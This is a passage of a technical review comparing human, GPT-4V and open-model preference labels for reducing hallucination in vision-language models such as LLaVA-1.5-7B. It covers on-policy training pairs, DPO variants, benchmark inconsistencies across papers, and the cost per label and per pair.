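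In the first table, GPT-4V's row differs from the others in who wrote the answers as well as who labeled them. VLFeedback's answers come from a pool of 12 models that includes LLaVA-1.5-7B. LLaVA-1.5-7B never wrote both answers in a pair, and if the models were drawn evenly, it wrote one of them in a sixth of the pairs. In the other three rows, it wrote every answer. Across those three rows, hallucination falls steadily as agreement rises.

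A second test by Yu and colleagues shows how much it can matter who writes the answers. They trained a student model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, on three sets of answer pairs, all using questions from the *RLHF-V* dataset. The first set was the original human-corrected data. For the second, the student wrote new answers and LLaVA-NeXT 34B labelled them claim by claim. The third kept the student's rejected answers but replaced its preferred answers with the human-written ones.

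| Training pairs | Object HalBench, response level (%) | AMBER accuracy (%) | AMBER F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-corrected (*RLHF-V*) | 28.5 | 76.4 | 84.6 |
| Student's own answers, open-model labels | 10.1 | 80.1 | 86.1 |
| The same, with human-written preferred answers | 25.7 | 73.3 | 83.0 |

Yu and colleagues say that the swap in the last row made the labels more precise and the preferred answers better. But the hallucination rate of the model trained on the new labels rose by 15.6 points, or about 47 answers in 300.

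They suggest that the human-written answers reintroduce superficial differences in style, which sampling from one model avoids. They add that the hallucinations in *RLHF-V* differ from the student model's own. Muffin wrote 38.7% of the dataset's original answers, the first LLaVA wrote 28.8%, and Zephyr_MM, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL-Chat wrote the rest. None came from the student, LLaVA-1.5-7B.

The table allows a rough test of the second explanation. The first and last rows both use human-written preferred answers, but the rejected answers in the last row are the student's own. If mismatched hallucinations were the main problem, that change should have helped a lot. It lowered the rate by only 2.8 points, about eight answers in 300. The comparison isn't clean, because the two texts in an *RLHF-V* pair are nearly identical, and pairing a human-written answer with the student's own loses that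 advantage. Even so, most of the harm seems to come from the preferred answers.

The direct evidence that different models hallucinate differently is also thin. Yu and colleagues infer it from models' scores on MMHal-Bench's eight question categories, where LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores have a correlation of −0.09 with Muffin's and −0.08 with the first LLaVA's. But with only eight points, the 95% interval for the −0.09 correlation runs from about −0.75 to 0.66. Category averages are also weak evidence of which objects a model invents.

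The test compares two ways of making a dataset. The human dataset was built around other models, and people did not label the student's own answers, so the test also doesn't show that people are worse labelers than LLaVA-NeXT.

### On-policy answers in 2025 and 2026

Later studies have found the same pattern with other writers. Each row below gives response-level hallucination rates on Object HalBench, with LLaVA-1.5-7B as the student.

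| Study | With the student's own answers (%) | Alternative (%) | What the alternative changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 10.1 | 25.7 | People wrote the preferred answers |
| *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data* | 13.7 | 24.3 | Preferred answers came from existing datasets |
| *Aligning with Your Own Voice* | 12.2 | 38.4 | GPT-4V wrote the preferred answers |
| Peng and colleagues | 4.3 | 4.8 | GPT-4 rewrote both answers |

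The second row comes from *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Their labeler is an open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, which they fine-tuned as a classifier on 8,400 answers labeled by the language model DeepSeek-V3. The classifier takes the image, the question, a reference answer and the student's answer, and estimates the probability that the student's answer contains a hallucination. When they replaced the preferred answers with the reference answers, the hallucination rate was almost 11 points higher, even though the reference answers should be at least as accurate as the student's own answers.

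Their explanation is that training against another model's mistakes can make the student's own most likely mistake more probable. Suppose the student is about to state the number of dogs and gives "three", which is wrong, a probability of 0.5, "one" 0.3 and "seven" 0.2. If training lowers "seven" to 0.1 because another model's rejected answer contained it, the other two rise in proportion, to 0.56 and 0.34, which puts "three" further ahead. On-policy pairs avoid this because the rejected answer contains "three". This is a good argument against rejected answers from other sources, but it doesn't explain their own experiment, where the student wrote the rejected answers in both cases.

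*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* examines the preferred answers instead. DPO's optimal model only reweights the reference model's answers, so an answer that the reference model would almost never write stays improbable even with a large weight. The paper concludes that DPO can never learn such answers. That is too strong in practice, since no answer has a probability of exactly zero, but the paper's measurements do show little learning. Across 200 answers that GPT-4V had heavily revised, ordinary DPO hardly changed the probabilities that the student gave to the revised text.

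Its remedy, OPA-DPO (on-policy alignment), adds a step before DPO. The student writes answers, GPT-4V corrects them with as few changes as possible, and the student is fine-tuned to imitate the corrected answers and a set of reference answers. DPO then starts with the fine-tuned student as its reference model. With 4,800 training examples, the hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 13.0% with the extra step and 23.0% without it. With half as many examples, the rates were 18.7% and 34.7%, so the model trained with the step hallucinated less than the one trained without it on twice the data. The labels and corrections were the same with and without the step, so label accuracy can't explain the difference. The model also mentioned about 48% of annotated objects on AMBER either way, so it didn't reduce hallucinations simply by saying less.

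In *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (Lim, Yun and colleagues, 2026), the student corrects its own descriptions. Two object detectors check the objects in each description, and two Qwen3-VL models check attributes and relations. A verdict counts only if both checkers agree. The student then uses these verdicts to rewrite the description, and also adds missing details. The checkers review the result, and descriptions that still fail after three attempts are discarded. Training on the remaining 5,200 pairs reduced the hallucination rate from 51.4% to 12.2%, while training on the same number of pairs with GPT-4V's text as the preferred answer reduced it only to 38.4%.

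This is the largest gap in the table and the hardest to interpret. The self-corrected answers had to pass repeated checks, but Lim and colleagues don't say whether GPT-4V's did. GPT-4V's own descriptions had a hallucination rate of 29.0% in their tests, so some of its preferred answers probably contained errors. The trained student also mentioned fewer of the annotated objects on AMBER, 40.8%, down from 50.5%. In the 13B version, the general perception score on MME fell from 1,528 to 1,364, and the text-reading part of it fell by almost half.

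GPT-4 rewrote both answers in the row for Peng and colleagues, so that row only looks like an exception. In the other three rows, only the preferred answer came from a new writer, so its style revealed the label. OmniLMM's pairs fit this reading, because OmniLMM wrote both answers in each pair and the pairs also reduced hallucination in four other models. Having the same writer produce both answers may therefore matter more than having the student write them.

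OPA-DPO's results are harder to explain this way, because the same two writers produce its pairs with and without the extra step. Perhaps a preferred answer has to be one the student could generate and also free of a style that identifies its writer. Sampling both answers from the student meets both conditions, so it is practical whichever explanation is right. But such pairs can't correct a mistake that appears in every answer the student gives.

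Peng and colleagues' tests of their method, SENTINEL, show that the text before a labelled sentence also matters. The student writes a description one sentence at a time, producing several candidates for each. A candidate becomes the preferred one if both object detectors find all its objects, and the rejected one if both fail to find one of them. The preferred sentence then joins the description, and the process repeats. Building on accurate sentences gave the 4.3% hallucination rate. Continuing from what the student would normally have written gave 8.6%, and continuing from a hallucinated sentence gave 14.3%. The detectors and labelling rule were the same in all three cases.

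Hallucinations become more frequent towards the end of a description, and Peng and colleagues found that removing a hallucination from the second sentence made later ones less likely. Labels on early errors may therefore be more useful for training than labels on late ones, though both count equally in an agreement figure.

### Better labels on the same kind of answers

More accurate labels still help in tests where the same model writes all the answers. Peng and colleagues found that requiring two detectors to agree led to clearly less hallucination than using either one alone. The trend is the same in the first table's three rows where LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote all the answers.

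Yu, Xu and colleagues provide the most informative test. They sample five answers per question and keep the question only if their classifier finds at least one answer with a hallucination and one without. When they kept every question, the dataset nearly doubled in size, but the results got worse:

| Training pairs | Object HalBench, response level (%) | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
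| Before this round of training | 48.7 | 50 |
| Only questions with a clean and a hallucinated answer | 13.7 | 34 |
| All questions | 19.0 | 65 |

According to the classifier, either both answers in each extra pair contained a hallucination or neither did. Adding these pairs raised the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench above its level before the round, even though lenient agreement might count many of them as successes. Training on a pair with two false answers still makes one of them more probable relative to the other. Strict accuracy is a better guide to training value than lenient agreement, and checking that the preferred answer is free of hallucination may be better than both.

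Yu, Xu and colleagues also tried to make training more robust to wrong labels, which ordinary DPO weights heavily. Their version multiplies each pair's loss by a factor that is 1 when the margin is zero, about 0.61 when it is 3 or −3, and never less than 0.5. This reduced the hallucination rate from 13.7% to 12.3% on Object HalBench and from 34% to 30% on MMHal-Bench, a difference of about four answers on each. The factor treats wrongly labelled pairs and hard examples the same way, and it also reduces the weight of pairs that the student has already learned. So the small gain, if it is real, may have little to do with label errors.

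### Why results from different papers don't rank the labelers

Comparing the best published model for each kind of label doesn't show which labels are best, because the three models were trained from different bases. In Yu and colleagues' main comparison, the hallucination rate on Object HalBench is 12.2% for the *RLHF-V* model, 27.1% for Silkie and 10.5% for the LLaVA-1.5-7B trained with *RLAIF-V*. Silkie's base started at 40.4% and LLaVA-1.5-7B at 54.5%, while Muffin, the base of *RLHF-V*, started at 50.5% in its own paper.

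Different teams get different results even for the same trained models, so limiting the comparison to one base model doesn't solve the problem. The figures below are all response-level hallucination rates on Object HalBench for versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Source of the figures | Untrained | HA-DPO | POVID | *RLAIF-V* | SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 54.5 | 39.9 | 48.1 | 10.5 | not tested |
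| Peng and colleagues | 52.7 | 37.0 | 33.4 | 7.8 | 4.3 |
| *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* | 55.7 | 54.0 | 50.7 | 16.0 | not tested |
| Yu, Xu and colleagues | 55.0 | 53.3 | 36.7 | 14.7 | not tested |
| Lim and colleagues | 51.4 | not tested | 45.8 | not tested | 12.6 |

SENTINEL's rate is three times as high in Lim and colleagues' retest as in its own paper. Several papers report an improvement of about 15 points for HA-DPO, but two others report less than two. The ranking of methods can also change, as HA-DPO beats POVID in the first row and loses to it in the next three. *RLAIF-V* does far better than both in all four comparisons, so large gaps hold across laboratories, but a gap of five or ten points between papers may not reflect a real difference. The untrained model's rate also varies, and *Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped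 Preference Optimization* (Pi et al., 2024) reports only 45.9%.

MMHal-Bench scores are no steadier. The first version of *RLAIF-V* reports 2.36 for untrained LLaVA-1.5-7B and the later version reports 1.86, although the category scores in the later version's supplement still average 2.36. The model was the same in both versions, yet the half-point difference is larger than the gain that either Silkie or LLaVA-RLHF's augmented procedure achieved. Li and colleagues report 2.42 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but Wang and colleagues quote the same score for the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, so it may not be the 7B model's score.

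### The missing experiment

A fair test would have people, a proprietary model and an open model label the same on-policy pairs. One student model would answer several thousand questions a few times each, and the researchers would choose the pairs of answers before labelling began. They would then train a copy of the student on each set of labels, using the same loss and number of pairs.

None of the studies above compares open-model, GPT-4V and human labels while holding everything else fixed. *RLAIF-V* comes closest by comparing three open labelers, but it included neither people nor GPT-4V. *DA-DPO* (2026), a study of how to weight easy and hard pairs, trains LLaVA-1.5-7B on both VLFeedback and the human-labelled LLaVA-RLHF data. The model is the same, but the two datasets have different questions and different writers, so the labels are only one of several differences.

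The experiment would have to handle ties, because each labeler leaves different pairs unranked. It is worth running both with every pair that a labeler ranked, which would favor a labeler that can separate close answers, and with only the pairs that all three ranked, which would isolate the effect of accuracy. All the labelers should also judge only hallucination and use the same method. Otherwise, comparing GPT-4V's direct scores with an open model's claim-level labels would again partly compare methods.

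The resulting models might differ little, because if two labelers agree on 90% of the pairs, their datasets differ in only a tenth of the labels. At hallucination rates near 15%, detecting a difference of three percentage points with 80% probability takes about 2,200 answers per model, far more than the 300 in Object HalBench. The comparison would also require repeating each training run several times and measuring how much of the image the models still describe.

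It would also be useful to train models on the most accurate labels with 5%, 10% and 20% of them flipped at random. Plotting these models' hallucination rates against label accuracy would give a curve for purely random errors. If a model trained on one labeler's labels hallucinated clearly more than the curve predicts for that accuracy, the labeler's errors would probably be systematic.

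## What each kind of label costs

Human labels cost roughly ten times as much per question as labels from either kind of model. It is less clear whether open models are cheaper than GPT-4V. At OpenAI's list price, the two cost about the same per question. At the price Li and colleagues report for VLFeedback, GPT-4V was much cheaper, but that price doesn't match OpenAI's list price.

### People

Li and colleagues say LLaVA-RLHF's human labels cost $0.50 per sample, but Sun and colleagues, who collected those labels, report a cost of $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons, or $0.30 each.

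Some recent text tasks cost less than that figure, and others cost more. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) paid $0.083 per label for short TikTok comments, based on a wage of £9 ($12) an hour. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) paid about £0.41 per example for three annotations. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers cost $0.41 per example, but 23 of the 41 workers were too unreliable to use, which raised the cost per usable example to $0.93.

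Nobody has published a price for the *RLHF-V* corrections, but a similar task allows a rough estimate. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), annotators spend two to five minutes correcting one aspect of a video's description. At $12 an hour, that is $0.40 to $1.00. If an *RLHF-V* correction takes as long, the 1,400 pairs would cost $560 to $1,400. This excludes the cost of reviewers and training, and training annotators was the video project's largest single cost.

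*MM-RLHF* doesn't give a price either. At the same wage, the six minutes its annotators spent on a long answer would cost $1.20. *MM-RLHF* acknowledges that human annotation is hard to scale and proposes sharing future work between annotators and its reward model.

### GPT-4V at list price

Li and colleagues report that each GPT-4V score cost $0.0003. Each sample has four answers scored on three scales, so its twelve scores cost $0.0036, which they round to $0.004. At that rate, the whole dataset of about 82,400 samples would cost $330. They say GPT-4V labels cost 1/45 as much as human labels, but the ratio is 1/125 using the $0.50 for human labels in their own table. It would be 1/75 using the $0.30 from Sun and colleagues.

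The larger problem is that the reported price of $0.004 per sample seems too low. In November 2023, OpenAI charged $0.01 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.03 per 1,000 output tokens for GPT-4 Turbo, which accepted images under the name gpt-4-vision-preview. A 1080 by 1080 pixel image alone cost $0.00765, almost twice the reported price of a whole sample.

The estimate below uses the length of the published guidelines and of GPT-4V's reasons in the two published examples. It assumes four answers of about 50 words each and 0.75 words per token.

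| Part of the request | Tokens | List price |
|---|---|---|
| One image, 1080 by 1080 pixels | 765 | $0.0077 |
| Guidelines for the three scales, about 500 words | 670 | $0.0067 |
| Question and four answers, about 200 words | 270 | $0.0027 |
| Scores and reasons, about 90 words per answer | 480 | $0.0144 |
| Total | 2,185 | $0.031 |

At this price, the dataset would cost about $2,600. Smaller images would reduce the total, but even without an image the request would cost $0.024, six times the reported figure. A misplaced decimal point may explain the difference, since $0.003 per score would give $0.036 per sample, close to the estimate. Li and colleagues may also have had a discount.

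Neither figure includes the cost of generating the answers. If the 12 models were sampled equally often, GPT-4V answered a third of the questions. Sending it those 27,500 images would cost about $210 at list price, excluding the charge for its output. Running the other 11 models also took computing time.

GPT-4V is sensitive to the order of the answers. Correcting for this with a second request, with the answers in a different order, would double the cost of a VLFeedback sample. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that a GPT-4 preference label for text costs $0.06, compared with $0.67 for a human label. That estimate probably already covers two requests, one for each order, because the paper's token counts come to only $0.03 per request.

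### Open models on rented machines

Yu and colleagues needed 48 hours on a machine with eight A100 GPUs to collect the *RLAIF-V* data for LLaVA-1.5-7B. That is 384 GPU-hours for four rounds of 4,000 questions each, or 86 GPU-seconds per question, including both generating and labelling the answers. Collecting data for OmniLMM took 50 hours.

*Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators* (2024) gives a rental price of $1.29 per A100-hour. The conversion is

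$$384 \times \$1.29 = \$495, \qquad \frac{\$495}{16{,}000} = \$0.031 \text{ per question}$$

If an A100 rents for $2 an hour, the total would be $768, or $0.048 per question. The rent would have to be 17 cents an hour to match the $0.004 per question reported for GPT-4V.

In the same 2024 study, a VLM took 0.28 seconds on an A100 to label one attribute of a face, at a cost of a hundredth of a cent. Labelling ten answers claim by claim, with eight claims each, would take 80 such checks, or about 22 seconds at that speed. A 34-billion-parameter labeller may well be slower.

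### Cost per pair

The cost comparison depends on the number of pairs per question. VLFeedback has about 4.8, *RLAIF-V* keeps at most two, and a human comparison normally yields one.

| Labels | Cost per question | Cost per pair | Includes writing the answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons (Sun and colleagues) | $0.30 | $0.30 | Not stated |
| Human corrections, estimated | $0.40 to $1.00 | $0.40 to $1.00 | Only the preferred answer |
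| GPT-4V, reported price | $0.004 | $0.0008 | No |
| GPT-4V, estimated list price | $0.031 | $0.0065 | No |
| Open model, claim-level (*RLAIF-V*) | $0.031 | At least $0.015 | Yes |

Labelling with open models was therefore not cheaper per pair than using GPT-4V, even at list price. Much of the gap arises because the open-model method kept only two pairs per question. If Li and colleagues had done the same, their GPT-4V pairs would have cost about $0.016 each. Including the cost of writing VLFeedback's answers would narrow the gap further, and could make the GPT-4V pairs more expensive.

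The *RLAIF-V* price is a minimum because ties and the length filter remove some pairs. Allowing for wrong labels changes it less. If only 70% of the pairs have a clear and correct winner, as the May 2024 accuracy figure may mean, each such pair costs $0.022, still far below the human price.

Xiao and colleagues compare all three sources but don't explain their estimates. For 16,000 pairs, they give $4,800 for people ($0.30 per pair), $1,600 for GPT-4V ($0.10) and $600 for their own detector and rewriter (about $0.04). The human figure per pair matches the price from Sun and colleagues.

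Labelling the 6,000 answers that trained the detector with GPT-4V would cost $600, at $0.10 each, but this figure may leave out computing. Xiao and colleagues report 5.7 hours of training and 5 seconds per new pair, or about 28 hours in all. Renting one A100 for that time would add $36, and renting eight would add $288. Further pairs would need only computing time, so the cost per pair falls as the dataset grows.

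### Cost per point of hallucination

The cost of reducing hallucination matters more to a developer than the cost of a label. The closest comparison is a test by Yu and colleagues that used equal amounts of data. GPT-4V's labels lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on Object HalBench by 16.6 points, and the open-model labels lowered it by 33.9.

Each point would cost about a sixth more with the open labels at list price, and nine times as much at the price Li and colleagues report, so the size of the gap depends on a disputed price. The two datasets also had different answer writers, and only the price of the open labels includes writing the answers.

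Comparisons between different models are even less reliable. Reducing a rate from 54% to 44% is probably easier than reducing it from 14% to 4%, and VLFeedback's spending also produced improvements in reading text and following instructions. No team looked for the smallest number of labels that would achieve its result. A controlled comparison of labelers would settle the question only if it also recorded all spending.

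A cheap label can also be poor value. About 200 *RLHF-V* corrections matched 2,200 LLaVA-RLHF comparisons. Those comparisons would cost $660, so corrections would be better value at any price below $3.30 each.

Training sometimes costs more than the labels. Silkie took up to 20 hours to train on 16 A100s, or about $413 at the same rental price, which is more than the reported cost of all its labels. For *RLAIF-V*, training took 6 hours on the eight-GPU machine, or $62, an eighth of the cost of collecting the data.

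### Prices in 2026

Open models are now clearly cheaper than the most expensive proprietary ones. In May 2026, *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* listed GPT-5.2 Pro at $21 per million input tokens and $168 per million output tokens. It listed a self-hosted open model at $0.05 to $0.25 per million tokens. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, whose prices may differ.

At these prices, the GPT-4V request above would cost $0.12 per sample with GPT-5.2 Pro and at most $0.0005 with the open model. These estimates assume the same number of tokens and no charge for hidden reasoning.

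Checking claims would widen the cost gap, because each question has to include the image again. Eighty questions of 800 tokens each would cost about $1.34 in input tokens with GPT-5.2 Pro, unless the provider discounts repeated input. With the open model, they would cost $0.003 to $0.016.

Cheaper proprietary models reduce this advantage. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* used the standard GPT-5.2 to label 25,974 comments in batches for $28, or about $0.001 each. That was a short text task, so images and long answers would cost more. Low self-hosting prices also depend on keeping the machines busy. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* reports that running its models on a university cluster would have cost more than the study spent, and argues that a provider's price isn't the true cost of a label.

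### Retired models and reproducibility

Li and colleagues labelled VLFeedback through gpt-4-vision-preview, and nobody can now repeat the labelling that way. OpenAI announced the model's retirement in June 2024, seven months after releasing it. A developer reports in the OpenAI forum thread *Has GPT-4 Vision Preview been replaced or removed?* that requests to it return an error.

The published labels remain available, but researchers can't label new answers with GPT-4V or test whether it regularly overlooks clocks. A newer model may label better, but it won't reproduce GPT-4V's errors.

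OpenAI is also retiring GPT-4V's successors and will shut down the remaining dated versions of GPT-4o on January 14, 2027. It gave three months' notice, although its policy is to give at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. It can retire preview models with two weeks' notice.

Model retirement also affects the benchmarks. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. MMHal-Bench uses GPT-4 as its grader, and the version from Amirloo and colleagues uses GPT-4o. Scores from other graders may not be comparable with the old ones.

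Anyone with a copy of an open model's weights can keep using it as a labeler, and no company can withdraw it. Repeating *RLAIF-V* also requires the same prompts, sampling settings and claim-splitting models.

### Terms of use and private images

When Li and colleagues collected their labels, OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. This restriction matters more to a company training a commercial assistant than to a university group, but both need to check the current terms before buying labels. Some open models' licences restrict commercial use.

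*RLTHF* (2025) notes that privacy and security rules can prevent companies that fine-tune models from seeing all of a customer's data, which makes human annotation more expensive. The same rules may forbid sending medical scans or identity documents to a model provider. In 2023, OpenAI promised not to train on data sent through its API, but the images still had to leave the customer's machines. A hospital can avoid sending images out by running an open labeler on its own hardware, but not by running one on GPUs rented elsewhere.

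### Paying again for each round

Developers can reuse a published dataset without paying for labels, but on-policy training needs new labels whenever the model changes. At the prices above, labelling one *RLAIF-V* round would cost up to $2,400 with human comparisons, about $126 with GPT-4V at list price and $124 with the open model, including the answers.

Labeling time also varies. Labeling with open models takes about 12 hours per round. The crowdworker studies in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* each finished within two days. Proprietary models can be slow when the provider limits requests. For example, *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) needed about 15 days to label its image preferences with GPT-4V, even with two parallel connections.
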